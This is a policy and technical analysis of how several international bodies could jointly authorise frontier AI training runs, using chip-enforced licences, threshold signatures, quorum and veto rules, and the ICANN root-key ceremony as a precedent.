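The more a signatory learns about a run, the more it could pass on to a competitor or an army. In the invented case, the rival state's regulator would want the training code, the data and the security plan. With these, its developers could copy the best methods, and its intelligence service would know which defences to attack. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial and strategic information among the risks of governing compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts, such as the number and location of chips, can reveal strategic secrets.

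The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow some of this exposure, since both American and Chinese inspectors would check the code. But it covers medium-sized runs that use approved techniques, where there is presumably less to steal. A developer would have far more to lose by letting inspectors examine a frontier run, and a defence ministry might refuse altogether. OpenAI limited what it would show even to evaluators it had chosen, so a rival government would probably be shown less.

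A partial answer is the *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Alice has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ in colour without revealing which is which. The friend hides the balls behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. Alice then says whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. When she is right every time, her friend is convinced that the colours differ, but he still can't tell which ball is red.

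In the same way, a developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model and prove, without revealing the weights, that the model with that fingerprint scored below some limit on a test of hacking ability.

Such proofs currently take far more computing to produce than the computation they verify. If, for illustration, proving the invented run took a thousand times as much computing as the run itself, the same 20,000 chips would need 250 years. A proof also works only for a precise statement, such as "the model scored 12%", and not for one like "the model is safe". Like the certificates that chips might issue, a proof would not reveal a hidden data centre.

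Confidential computing takes less compute because it relies on the chip instead of a mathematical proof. Both sides agree on the code, and the chip runs it on the developer's model and the evaluator's private test, then releases only the result. NVIDIA's recent chips have this feature, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it is secure against every state. The Board also suggests neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and says most of the methods it covers need years of research before anyone could use them.

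Without such tools, a signatory that cannot check the evidence only ratifies someone else's decision. Suppose the scientific agency in the invented case receives a 300-page safety case with the test data blacked out. Its decision to sign or refuse would depend mostly on whether it trusts the developer. The agency would still have a veto, but it couldn't use it to separate dangerous runs from safe ones. Full access would help only if the agency also had staff who could interpret the evidence.

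The signatories could instead send in one inspection team that they all trust and receive only its conclusions. That would protect most of the secrets, but the inspectors would in effect make the decision, and the five signatures would add little unless each body had a say in choosing the team.

### A threshold that erodes

The signatories would see a file only if the run was large enough to need approval. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an international body might ideally approve a safety case, but the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough for that. The paper treats a limit on compute as a substitute, which gets worse as algorithms improve.

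If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C/rᵗ after t years. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report models at a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Two years later, a capability that initially took that much compute would take 10²⁶/9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if the need fell 3-fold a year, and 10²⁶/36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if it fell 6-fold. The invented cluster would need six months for the original run, but two years later it would need only about 20 days at the slower rate of decline and five at the faster one. Even the much stricter ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would no longer cover that capability after about 4.2 years at the slower rate and 2.6 years at the faster one.

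Both rates are assumptions, and the uncertainty matters because after two years the 3-fold and 6-fold results differ by a factor of four. The true rate may differ between capabilities, and a technique that saves compute on small models may save more or less on large ones. Some gains also come after training, for example when a model reasons for longer before it answers, and a threshold based on total training compute would miss them.

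The signatories could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would cover more developers and more harmless runs. They could let the threshold fall on a fixed schedule unless they all agreed to hold it, so that no single signatory could block the cuts. They would still have to guess how fast it should fall.

OpenAI has proposed thresholds based on capability instead, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It prefers to start with perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text) combined with other tests. This would reflect improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. But OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. Before training, the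 signatories would have only a forecast of the model's perplexity, supplied by the developer asking for permission.

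## How could chips enforce the requirement?

A chip can check whether the right bodies have signed a file, though it cannot assess a safety case. Petrie's off-switch shows how a chip could require a fresh licence before it works. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) shows how a chip could count signatures from several parties. Nobody appears to have built a chip that does both, so the worked example below combines the two designs and applies them to the invented run.

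### One authorisation, step by step

1. The developer puts the training code, the compute budget and the safety case into one file and computes its *digest*, a short number that serves as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a standard method, gives a 256-bit digest for a file of any size. Changing one character changes the digest completely, so nobody can swap the plan after the bodies have read it.
2. Each chip generates a *nonce*, a random number that it will accept only once, and the developer sends the nonces to the five bodies with the file.
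3. Each body that approves uses its secret key to sign a licence containing the digest, the nonce and the amount of computing it allows.
4. The chip checks the signatures against the public keys stored inside it and counts how many of the five bodies have signed.
5. The chip checks that the nonce in the licence is the one it has just issued. An old licence carries an old nonce, so the chip rejects it.
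6. The chip adds the permitted amount to its *usage allowance*. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the chip stops.

Without the nonce, the developer could save January's licence and load it again every month. Petrie makes the nonce 128 bits long. A million chips with 10,000 checking circuits each, renewing twice a day for five years, would use about 36 trillion nonces. The chance that a new nonce matched any of them would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

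The bodies could also use the allowance to approve a run in stages. To permit only the first 10²⁵ FLOP of the hypothetical run, they would give each of the 20,000 chips an allowance of 5 × 10²⁰ operations. The chips would stop after using it up unless the bodies signed again.

These steps face two difficulties in a real data centre. First, in Petrie's design the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power. Chips in large clusters restart often, so the signatories would have to answer requests at night and at weekends, or let a machine sign on their behalf. Second, Petrie's licence covers only the nonce, not the digest, so a chip with a valid licence would run any code. He leaves licences for particular workloads to future work. Holding the developer to the signed plan requires hardware that can compare the plan with what the chip is doing, which is much harder than checking a signature.

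### Three of five, with and without a veto

Petrie and Aarne set out the counting rule in a couple of dozen lines of code. They wrote it for software updates, but it would work equally well for training runs. The program takes the signatures one at a time. It skips any from a body that isn't on its list, and any second signature from the same body. It checks the rest against the stored public keys and approves as soon as it has found k valid ones. To make the agency a mandatory signatory, a programmer would need to add only the condition that its signature is among the valid ones.

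The table applies both rules to the five bodies in the invented case, with the quorum lowered to three to keep it short.

| Valid signatures on the licence | Any three of five | Any three, including the scientific agency |
|---|---|---|
| Both regulators and the auditors | Chips run | Chips stay idle |
| Both regulators and the scientific agency | Chips run | Chips run |
| Everyone except the scientific agency | Chips run | Chips stay idle |
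| The scientific agency and one regulator | Chips stay idle | Chips stay idle |
| The scientific agency, and one regulator twice | Chips stay idle | Chips stay idle |

Ten different trios can approve a run under the plain rule. Only the six that include the agency can approve it under the rule that requires the agency's approval.

### Separate signatures or one shared key

So far each body has had its own key. Cryptographers can also divide a single key into shares, so that any three of the five holders can produce one ordinary signature together. This is called a *threshold signature*.

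The key can be split using school algebra. Suppose it is 7. Whoever sets up the system picks a random quadratic that equals 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x + 2x², and gives each of the five bodies one of its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points determine a quadratic, so any three bodies can recover the key. The first three would compute 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two bodies learn nothing about the key, because every possible key fits some quadratic through their two points. Real systems do the same arithmetic with very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

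In a threshold signature, nobody reassembles the key. The formula for Schnorr signatures, a common type, is linear in the key, so each body can compute a partial signature from its own share, and anyone can then combine the parts with the same weights (3, −3 and 1 in the example). This method also allows a veto. If the scientific agency holds three of seven shares, the other four bodies hold one each, and a signature requires five, then the agency needs two partners and the other four cannot sign without it.

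A shared key simplifies the chip's design, since the chip stores one public key and checks one signature. It also lets the signatories change. Petrie would build the public keys into the circuit so that nobody can alter them after manufacture. With separate keys, that would fix the list of signatories for the life of the chip, but the holders of a shared key can issue new shares to a new group without changing the public key. The old shares still work, though, so three former signatories who had kept theirs could go on signing.

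A bigger drawback of a standard threshold signature is that it doesn't show who took part. If an approved run ended in disaster, every body could deny having approved it. Separate signatures leave a record of who approved, which seems worth the extra circuitry for rival states. Petrie and Aarne point out, however, that although a signature proves that a party approved something, proving that a party did *not* sign would take evidence from every device that holds its key.

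### Where the check takes place

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to enforce AI agreements, distinguishes limiting what a chip can do from authorisation, which means approving in advance what people may run on it. The available designs are better at limiting chips than at authorising what runs on them.

Petrie would scatter thousands of small *security blocks* across each chip. Each block performs a simple task the chip needs, such as routing data left or right, and stops when its allowance runs out. Errors in a few places would spoil the whole calculation, so anyone trying to bypass the limit would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. The circuit that checks signatures takes up nearly all of a block. It needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors,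 or 0.5%.

Ansari doubts that the blocks can stay so small once engineers add the protections found in payment cards, but even if they grew fivefold, they would take up only 2.5% of the chip. The number of signatures looks like a bigger practical problem. Every block issues its own nonce, so the 20,000 chips in the invented case would send out 200 million nonces at each renewal, and every signatory would have to sign for all of them. One signature could cover a long list of nonces, but then each block would need extra circuitry to find its own entry. The nonces also have to leave the data centre, and Petrie concedes that operators of sealed-off sites may worry about what else could leave with them.

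The flexHEG design puts the check in a single *guarantee processor* next to the AI chip, inside a protective enclosure. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, perhaps on a modified network card, so the processor could monitor some of what the chip is doing. The developer's software would declare each step of the work, and the processor would recompute a random sample to check the declarations. This would provide the missing connection between the digest and the run, though Petrie and Aarne say that it needs significant research first.

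The processor could also limit a run to its approved size, but it would have to avoid counting the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends the result back. If each chip kept a single running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although only 3,000 operations took place. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having every processor keep a separate count for each chip whose work has reached it. Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so the list for the invented run would need only 0.6 megabytes.

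How strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose. If states only want to verify past use, tampering must leave traces that an inspector can see. If they want to prevent future use, the enclosure must disable the chip before anyone can reach the processor. Manufacturers have sold small security modules with this kind of protection for decades, but Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the highest American certification. Engineers would still have to adapt the technology to AI chips, which give off far more heat.

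Data-centre software is the quickest option. A cloud company could refuse to assign chips to a job until it had checked the signatures, and Ansari notes that cloud companies already suspend customers and limit their access to chips. This could work where a developer rents its chips from a company that obeys the regulator. It would do little to constrain a developer that owns its data centre, because the developer can replace the software. Security features in current chips can help prove which software ran, but Petrie and Aarne point out that these features don't stop the owner from running something else.

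### Who signs changes to the rules

The checking program itself needs protection, because anyone who could replace it would no longer need a licence. Phones and laptops already install new firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) only if the manufacturer has signed it. Petrie and Aarne would require signatures from k of n parties instead, so that no single party could impose harsh restrictions on everyone. The number of signatures required could depend on the change. Rewriting the whole system might take a large majority, while adjusting a compute limit within an agreed range might take fewer.

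An update can also change who approves later updates, which could undo a veto. Suppose the scientific agency must sign every training run, but any four of the five bodies can approve an update. The other four could then remove the agency from the list of required signers and start a run without it. The agency's veto over runs is only secure if it can also veto changes to the signing rule.

New rules take effect only once they are installed, and an operator might choose not to install them. Petrie and Aarne propose putting a minimum version number in every operating licence, so that a chip with old rules stops working when its current licence expires. With three-month licences, an operator could ignore an emergency restriction for up to three months. Shorter licences would shorten this delay but require more frequent signing.

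### Splitting the model instead

The parties could instead use *model splitting*, in which each party keeps some of the weights on its own machines and the model works only if they all take part. If a model had 100 layers and each of the five bodies held 20, every request would have to pass through all five data centres in turn. Each body could then stop the model by switching off its own machines, without special chips.

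This scheme requires unanimity, so each body has a veto. A three-of-five version could divide the model into ten parts, one for each pair of bodies, and give copies of each part to the three bodies outside that pair. Any three bodies would then hold the whole model between them, while any two would lack exactly one part. But that part is only a tenth of the model, so two bodies might be able to train a replacement for much less than the cost of training the whole model. Splitting the model also slows it down, because data has to travel between sites for every word it produces, and the traffic would be far heavier during training.

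*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists shared control of models as an unsolved problem and describes many of the tools it covers as "hypothetical and speculative". Splitting a model seems most useful when several governments own the finished model together, but it gives outsiders no control over a developer who trains alone.

### A working civilian precedent

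Several people from different countries have jointly guarded one key for the whole internet since 2010. When a computer looks up a website's address, digital signatures let it check that nobody has altered the answer. The signatures form a chain with the root *key signing key* at the top. ICANN (2026), the non-profit that coordinates internet names and numbers, described the system in May, when it was about to replace the key.

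The secret key stays inside tamper-resistant modules that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if someone interferes with them, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). Fourteen people from the technical community, seven for each of two sites, serve as cryptographic officers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, a list kept by the ICANN unit that runs the root, includes only one American among the 14. The others come from countries including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. Seven more people hold shares of a recovery key. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN or Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone, may serve.

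Three of the seven officers at a site must activate their smart cards to use the key, and the organisers try to have at least four present in case one can't take part. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* also requires two administrators, two witnesses, two people to open the safes, an outside auditor and several others, so a signing takes about a dozen people. According to IANA's *KSK Key Management Procedure v3.7* (2024), each officer's deposit box opens only with the officer's key and a second key held by the administrator, who is a staff member. In practice, the rule is therefore three of seven plus the operator, which gives the operator the same kind of veto as the scientific agency.

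Most of the problems have involved equipment and timing. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, recount that engineers planned to replace the key for the first time in October 2017 but waited a year because signals from the internet suggested that some systems didn't have the new one. In 2021 the pandemic forced officers to attend remotely. In 2023 the organisers generated a new key but had to retire it because the manufacturer no longer supported the modules protecting it. They bought modules from another supplier and started again. The next new key took over on 11 October 2026, and JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) says that ICANN was looking into reports that some systems were affected. Smaller slips seem to be common. One officer told LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry, that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in the officer's two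 years to follow the script without exceptions.

This record suggests that a mixed group can look after a key for many years. It is weaker evidence that such a group could issue operating licences, because the root key is rarely used. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, the officers meet about four times a year to sign a set of working keys for the next three months. Verisign holds these working keys and uses them for everyday signing. AI signatories could similarly meet every quarter to approve a working key that issues licences automatically. But whoever held that key could license any chip until the next meeting, which is a lot of power to give to one organisation.

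The root officers also have no reason to refuse. They check that the staff follow the procedure, and everyone in the room wants the signature to go ahead. The people who run internet look-up servers choose to check the signatures, so the system doesn't have to work against the machines' owners, which makes it a different engineering problem from a chip that has to resist a determined owner.

### Lost keys, stolen keys and the chipmaker

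If all the keys that can issue licences are lost, every chip that depends on them stops working permanently. To prevent this, Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. To protect against theft, Petrie also recommends secure modules and different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key doesn't unlock them all. These aims conflict somewhat, because each backup is another copy that someone could steal.

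A quorum helps protect against both loss and theft of keys, but a veto removes most of the protection against loss. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five bodies has an independent 1% chance of permanently losing its key in a given year. Under three-of-five, the chips stop for good only if at least three bodies lose their keys, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100,000. If the scientific agency must always sign, the chance rises to about 1 in 100, because losing the agency's key is enough. A mandatory signatory would therefore need better backups than the other bodies. A thief has to steal three keys under either rule, but with the veto one of them must be the agency's.

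The company that makes the chip decides which public keys go into the circuit, and if it alone signs the firmware, it can replace the checking program at any time. It would in effect be an extra signatory not named in any treaty, and its home government might be able to give it orders. A hidden weakness in the design would also affect every chip in a production run, which is why Ansari considers supply-chain interference a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips.

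Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of the guarantee processor and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Alternatively, each device could carry three processors from different manufacturers and act on what two of them agree on. Publishing the design of a small separate processor would reveal few trade secrets, unlike publishing the design of a whole AI chip. This is an advantage over Petrie's blocks, which are scattered among the chipmaker's own circuits.

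### How ready the technology is

Ansari's survey gives a rough idea of how far along each part is. He reviewed the literature from 2022 to 2026, merged overlapping proposals into twenty mechanisms, and rated each on a scale adapted from engineers' technology readiness levels, which run from 1 to 9. "Currently deployable" (levels 7 to 9) means working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" (4 to 6) means the remaining work is ordinary engineering. "Requires R&D" (2 and 3) covers plausible ideas without a prototype, and "speculative" (1) covers concepts with no clear route to one. He based the ratings on what others had written, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed, and did not test any of the hardware.

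| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies refusing access | Currently deployable |
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable |
| Remote checks using existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Verifiable claims from a guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
| Operating licences enforced by chips | Requires R&D |
| Disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
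| Multi-party control of training runs | Speculative |

Multi-party control gets a lower rating than the off-switches it would depend on. A short program can count signatures, so the cryptography can't be the reason. There are open questions about managing keys, choosing signatories and handling those that don't respond, and Ansari also asks how much delay the approvals would add. Choosing signatories is a political problem that no prototype would solve. Delay would matter every time a chip restarted and had to wait for several organisations to answer, even though the chip can check a signature in a fraction of a second.

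One part of the scheme is already on the market. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, which unlocks features of a processor when the customer buys a licence. The product shows that licensing a chip is practical, but not that the lock would hold against a hostile state, because it has a single seller and its customers have little reason to attack their own machines.

New chips would also take years to replace old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older generation was no longer useful for frontier work, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. If chipmakers had begun in October 2026, that point would come between mid-2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites an earlier estimate by Aarne and others of 18 months to four years for development and four more for wide deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in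 total. Aarne worked on both estimates, so they are not independent. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* concludes from such lead times that researchers can't wait until governments ask for the technology.

Until then, chips already in data centres would run without the required signatures. If the developer in the invented case already owned its 20,000 H100s, a refusal from all five bodies would not stop the run. A firmware update might make some older chips require licences, but the manufacturer would have to write and sign it and the owner would have to install it. Petrie and Aarne also consider adding a guarantee processor to existing machines. They think this could take two to four years if it proved straightforward, though an owner could detach an added processor more easily than a built-in one.

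The remaining option is to find the chips and move them into monitored facilities, as the draft by Scher and colleagues requires. *The Closing Window* (2026), which looks at how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, recommends that states identify chip stockpiles at home and abroad. It also recommends that they discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing from large data centres instead, and require that new chips work only if they can prove their location.

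The old chips will still run after the newer ones dominate. They won't be competitive for frontier work, but as algorithms improve, a hidden cluster of old H100s could train models that once needed a much larger cluster.

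## How many signatures should be required, and what happens when one is withheld?

Requiring more signatures will stop more dangerous training runs but also more safe ones. No quorum avoids both mistakes, so the designers have to decide whether allowing a dangerous run or blocking a safe one worries them more. They also need a plan for missing signatures, because a chip that has received four signatures out of five has no information about why the fifth is missing. The fifth body may object, still be reading the file, want something in return, or have lost its key.

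### When anyone can act, and when anyone can block

It is risky to let anyone act who wants to, even if everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but it took only one who thought it harmless. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

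In their model, N people each estimate an initiative's true value V with a random error added, and anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, one person wrongly pursues a harmful initiative with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of the N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so rises to about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

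In this model, the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and the most optimistic of five estimates is usually too high, even though nobody is selfish or biased. AI development works like this today, since any company with enough chips can start a training run.

If all five must agree, the person with the most pessimistic estimate decides instead. For an initiative with a true value of +1, each person wrongly refuses 16% of the time, so at least one of the five blocks it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. Their example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes serve national interests, but others may reflect an honest judgement about the common good. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would hinder peace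 talks.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their information first and, if they still disagree, hold a majority vote. A majority vote in effect follows the middle estimate, so one extreme estimate has little effect. In their five-person model, voting did nearly as well as a decision by someone who knew the true value.

They also question their own advice, because much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who acted against almost everyone's wishes. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this point to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. The historical record may overstate those benefits, because people remember successes better than failures. It is also a poor guide to actions that might cause irreversible harm on a very large scale, because there have been few of them.

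### Five signatories and two kinds of mistake

Suppose each of the five bodies in the invented case approves a dangerous run 20% of the time and refuses a safe one 10% of the time. These percentages are made up. The example also assumes that every run is either dangerous or safe, that the bodies vote honestly, and that their mistakes are independent. Independence is a strong assumption, because five bodies that read the same safety case may all miss the same flaw.

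Under unanimity, a dangerous run goes ahead only if all five bodies wrongly approve it, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. A safe run goes ahead only if all five approve it, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the bodies wrongly refuse 41% of safe runs. With a quorum of three, the probability that a run goes ahead is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five bodies approve it. If the scientific agency must be one of the three, a dangerous run goes ahead only if the agency wrongly approves it (20%) and at least two of the other four bodies do too (18%), which gives 3.6%.

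| Signatures needed | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 67% | 0.001% |
| Any three | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Any three, including the scientific agency | 3.6% | 10.3% |
| Any four | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| Any four, including the scientific agency | 0.5% | 14.7% |
| All five | 0.03% | 41% |

Adding the agency's veto to a quorum of three prevents about a third of the wrong approvals, but it makes wrong refusals twelve times as common. A quorum of four with no veto prevents more wrong approvals and adds fewer wrong refusals. If the assumptions hold and the only aim is to make fewer mistakes, requiring one more signature is better than making one body's signature mandatory. The case for a veto then depends on the agency differing from the other bodies, for example by being more accurate or by making different mistakes.

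The choice between three, four and five signatures depends on how much worse a wrong approval is than a wrong refusal. Suppose developers submit 1,000 runs and ten are dangerous. Raising the quorum from three to four prevents about half a dangerous run on average and blocks 72 more safe ones, or about 140 safe runs for every dangerous run prevented. Raising it from four to five blocks roughly 5,000 safe runs for every further dangerous run prevented. Much of the disagreement about the quorum therefore comes from disagreement about how bad the worst outcome could be. Someone who expects a dangerous run to resemble a serious industrial accident would probably stop at three or four, while someone who thinks it could kill everyone might reasonably insist on five.

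The same figures give a body reason to be wary of refusing alone. Suppose one body concludes that a run is dangerous after the other four have approved it. This happens with 0.13% of dangerous runs (0.8 × 0.2⁴) and 6.6% of safe ones (0.1 × 0.9⁴), so it is 51 times as common when the run is safe. Even if half of all runs were dangerous, a run that only this body rejected would be 98% likely to be safe. Bostrom and colleagues argue more generally that anyone who can block a decision alone should consider what it means that everyone else wants to go ahead.

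However, a body may refuse alone because it has seen evidence that the others haven't, and then it should not defer to them. It is also dangerous for all five bodies to defer to one another, because each might sign despite its doubts, expecting the others to catch any real problem.

The error rates also change if the bodies review a run more than once. If each review started afresh, a developer who submitted the same dangerous plan five times would have a 26% chance of getting it approved at least once under a quorum of three. Checkpoints make it more likely that a safe run is stopped. On the same assumption, a safe run that needs approval at the start and at three later checkpoints has an 88% chance of being stopped at some point under unanimity, compared with 3.4% under a quorum of three. Both effects would be smaller in practice, because real reviews would not start afresh. For example,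 a body that approved one stage would probably approve the next unless the tests turned up something new. Still, both effects are reasons to limit resubmissions and to require fewer signatures at each checkpoint than a single approval for the whole run would need.

### How much power a veto carries

Game theorists measure voting power with the Shapley-Shubik index. If the five bodies sign one after another in a random order, the body whose signature completes the approval is *pivotal*. A body's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. If no body is mandatory, all five have an index of 0.2.

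If approval requires three signatures and one must be the scientific agency's, the agency is pivotal whenever it signs third, fourth or fifth, so its index is 0.6. The other four bodies share the remaining 0.4, or 0.1 each. The agency therefore has six times as much power as the regulator of a major state, and that state might object during the negotiations.

A higher quorum reduces the agency's share of power. If four signatures are required, the agency is pivotal only when it comes fourth or fifth, so its index falls to 0.4 and each of the others rises to 0.15. Under unanimity, all five bodies return to 0.2. The index measures only how power is divided, so it doesn't capture the fact that any one of them can still stop everything.

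Power is much less evenly divided in the Security Council, where a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. By the same calculation, the five permanent members hold about 98% of the power, and the other ten share the rest. The index treats every order of voting as equally likely, so it ignores alliances. If two of the five bodies in the invented case always sign together, they have more influence than their separate figures suggest.

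### Why a signature might be missing

A signature may be missing because a body has refused based on the evidence, is slow, is bargaining over something else, or is unable to sign. The chip does the same thing in all four cases, so the people running the scheme have to find out which one applies.

It would help if a body that objects to a run signed a refusal that identifies the run and gives a reason. The other bodies would then know that silence is not a refusal, and they could handle it under a different rule. An honest refusal should stop the run, or at least count fully against the quorum, because the scheme exists to stop dangerous runs.

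Slow reviews should have a deadline. Diplomats sometimes use a *silence procedure*, which treats a text as acceptable unless somebody objects by a set time. This makes it harder to veto a text quietly by delaying, because a member has to object openly. In March 2024 the United States twice put a draft on North Korea through this procedure at the Security Council, and both times China and Russia objected before the deadline, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024).

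Treating silence as approval would be dangerous for a new training run, because a body could be counted as approving it when its connection had simply been cut. It would also be awkward to implement. A chip that requires five signatures would still lack one, so the bodies that did respond would need to be able to sign a temporary permission themselves. That might be reasonable for renewing a harmless run, but it gives up some of the protection of the original quorum.

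Withholding a signature to gain bargaining power is the hardest case to identify. Suppose the rival state's regulator finds nothing wrong with the run but will sign only if the other state drops a tariff. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 idle chips cost $960,000 a day, so the regulator can apply pressure by asking more questions and delaying the run. Requiring regulators to give reasons for not signing wouldn't prevent this, because anyone can find something to query in a long safety case. A quorum of four is a better defence, since the developer can go ahead without that regulator, but it doesn't help if the regulator's signature is mandatory.

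### Small outages and frequent renewals

A body may be unable to sign because of a lost key, a power cut, a strike, or a war that cuts its communications. This matters more if licences are short. Suppose the 90-day run needs three approvals, each lasting 30 days, and each body has a 2% chance of being unavailable when an approval is due.

Under unanimity, the run continues without interruption only if all five bodies are available all three times. The probability of that is 0.98¹⁵, or 74%, so the chance of an interruption is 26% even if nobody objects. With a quorum of four, an approval fails only if at least two bodies are missing, which happens 0.38% of the time, and the chance of an interruption over the whole run is 1.1%. If one of the four must be the scientific agency, that chance rises to 6.5%, almost entirely because of the agency's own outages.

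Buterin's scheme, which needs signatures from all three bodies every week, would be more fragile. With the same 2% figure, the chance of at least one missed signature is 55% over 13 weeks and 96% over a year. Any missed signature would stop industrial AI chips across the world.

Asking again can help if outages are short. Suppose the bodies get a second request a day before the old licence runs out, and each again has an independent 2% chance of being unavailable. The chance of an interruption under unanimity then falls from 26% to 0.6%. A second request doesn't help with a long outage, such as when a government has collapsed or a body's staff cannot travel. Outages may also be linked, since one war or one faulty software update could affect several bodies at once. A mandatory signatory would therefore need deputies in other countries as well as backup keys.

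### Expiry dates and extensions

In an appendix to their study of flexHEGs, proposed chips that follow a shared ruleset, Aarne and Petrie discuss several ways to handle deadlock. The mechanisms are meant for approving rules rather than runs, but most would work for either.

Each update to the rules has a limited *lifetime*, perhaps three months. A clock in the device tracks the time, and when the lifetime runs out, the device locks until its owner installs a newer update. This stops owners from keeping old rules indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie suggest about a month for early versions, so that the approvers can fix bugs quickly, and longer periods once the software is stable.

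With an expiry date, every device locks if the approvers can't agree on the next update. A single approver could use this to extract concessions. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse possibility, in which one state has secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips and refuses to sign. Its rivals' chips would lock while its own kept running.

The main proposed remedy is to require fewer signatures to extend the current rules than to adopt new ones. A new ruleset might need all five signatures, while an extension needs only three. If four states want stricter rules and one refuses, three states can extend the old rules while talks continue. This prevents a lockdown, but the state that prefers the old, looser rules then loses nothing by holding out unless the others are willing to withhold the extension, which would stop their own chips too.

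Requiring only one signature for an extension would also let a state cheat. Suppose all five states sign a stricter ruleset after an accident. One of them could secretly extend the old ruleset and keep using it in a hidden data centre, because the chips there could not detect that a newer ruleset existed.

Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder but makes it easier to hold everyone hostage. If an extension needs e of the five signatures, it takes e states to cheat and 6 − e states to block the extension:

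| Signatures needed to extend | States needed to extend old rules secretly | States needed to block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | Five |
| Two | Two | Four |
| Three | Three | Three |
| Four | Four | Two |
| Five | Five | One |

The two numbers always add up to six, so no choice of e protects well against both. Three is the obvious compromise for five states. With only three approvers, a majority is two, so two blocs could gang up on the third, as Aarne and Petrie point out.

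Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical measures. Chips could report which version of the rules they are running, although a state could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit. The approvers' keys could be kept in secure processors that number every signature and will not sign two conflicting updates. The second measure would directly address secret extensions, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

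Extensions work differently when the signatures cover individual runs. If the five bodies have approved the first 10²⁵ FLOP of a run and then disagree about the next stage, an extension would let the developer exceed that amount. Any three bodies could then overrule the scientific agency by calling their approval an extension. To preserve its veto, the agency would have to be one of the three, or extensions would have to be too small to matter.

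### Fallback rules and ratchets

With a *baseline ruleset*, chips would switch to a restricted mode when the current rules expire, instead of locking completely. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because it would guarantee that people can always do sufficiently small computations. If the baseline also covered most uses other than AI research, a state that refused to sign could no longer threaten hospitals or banks that depend on finished models.

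The baseline would help developers less, because in the invented case the run would still stop and the developer would be under pressure to give the hold-out what it wants. Aarne and Petrie think major states would find it unacceptable to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely. They also expect a baseline ruleset to be very difficult to build into early hardware.

The approvers could try to prevent abuse by restricting future rules, for example by agreeing that no ruleset may disadvantage a particular state. But unfairness is hard to define in terms a chip could check. A rule that slows down one type of processor may be a sensible precaution or an attempt to harm the country that makes it.

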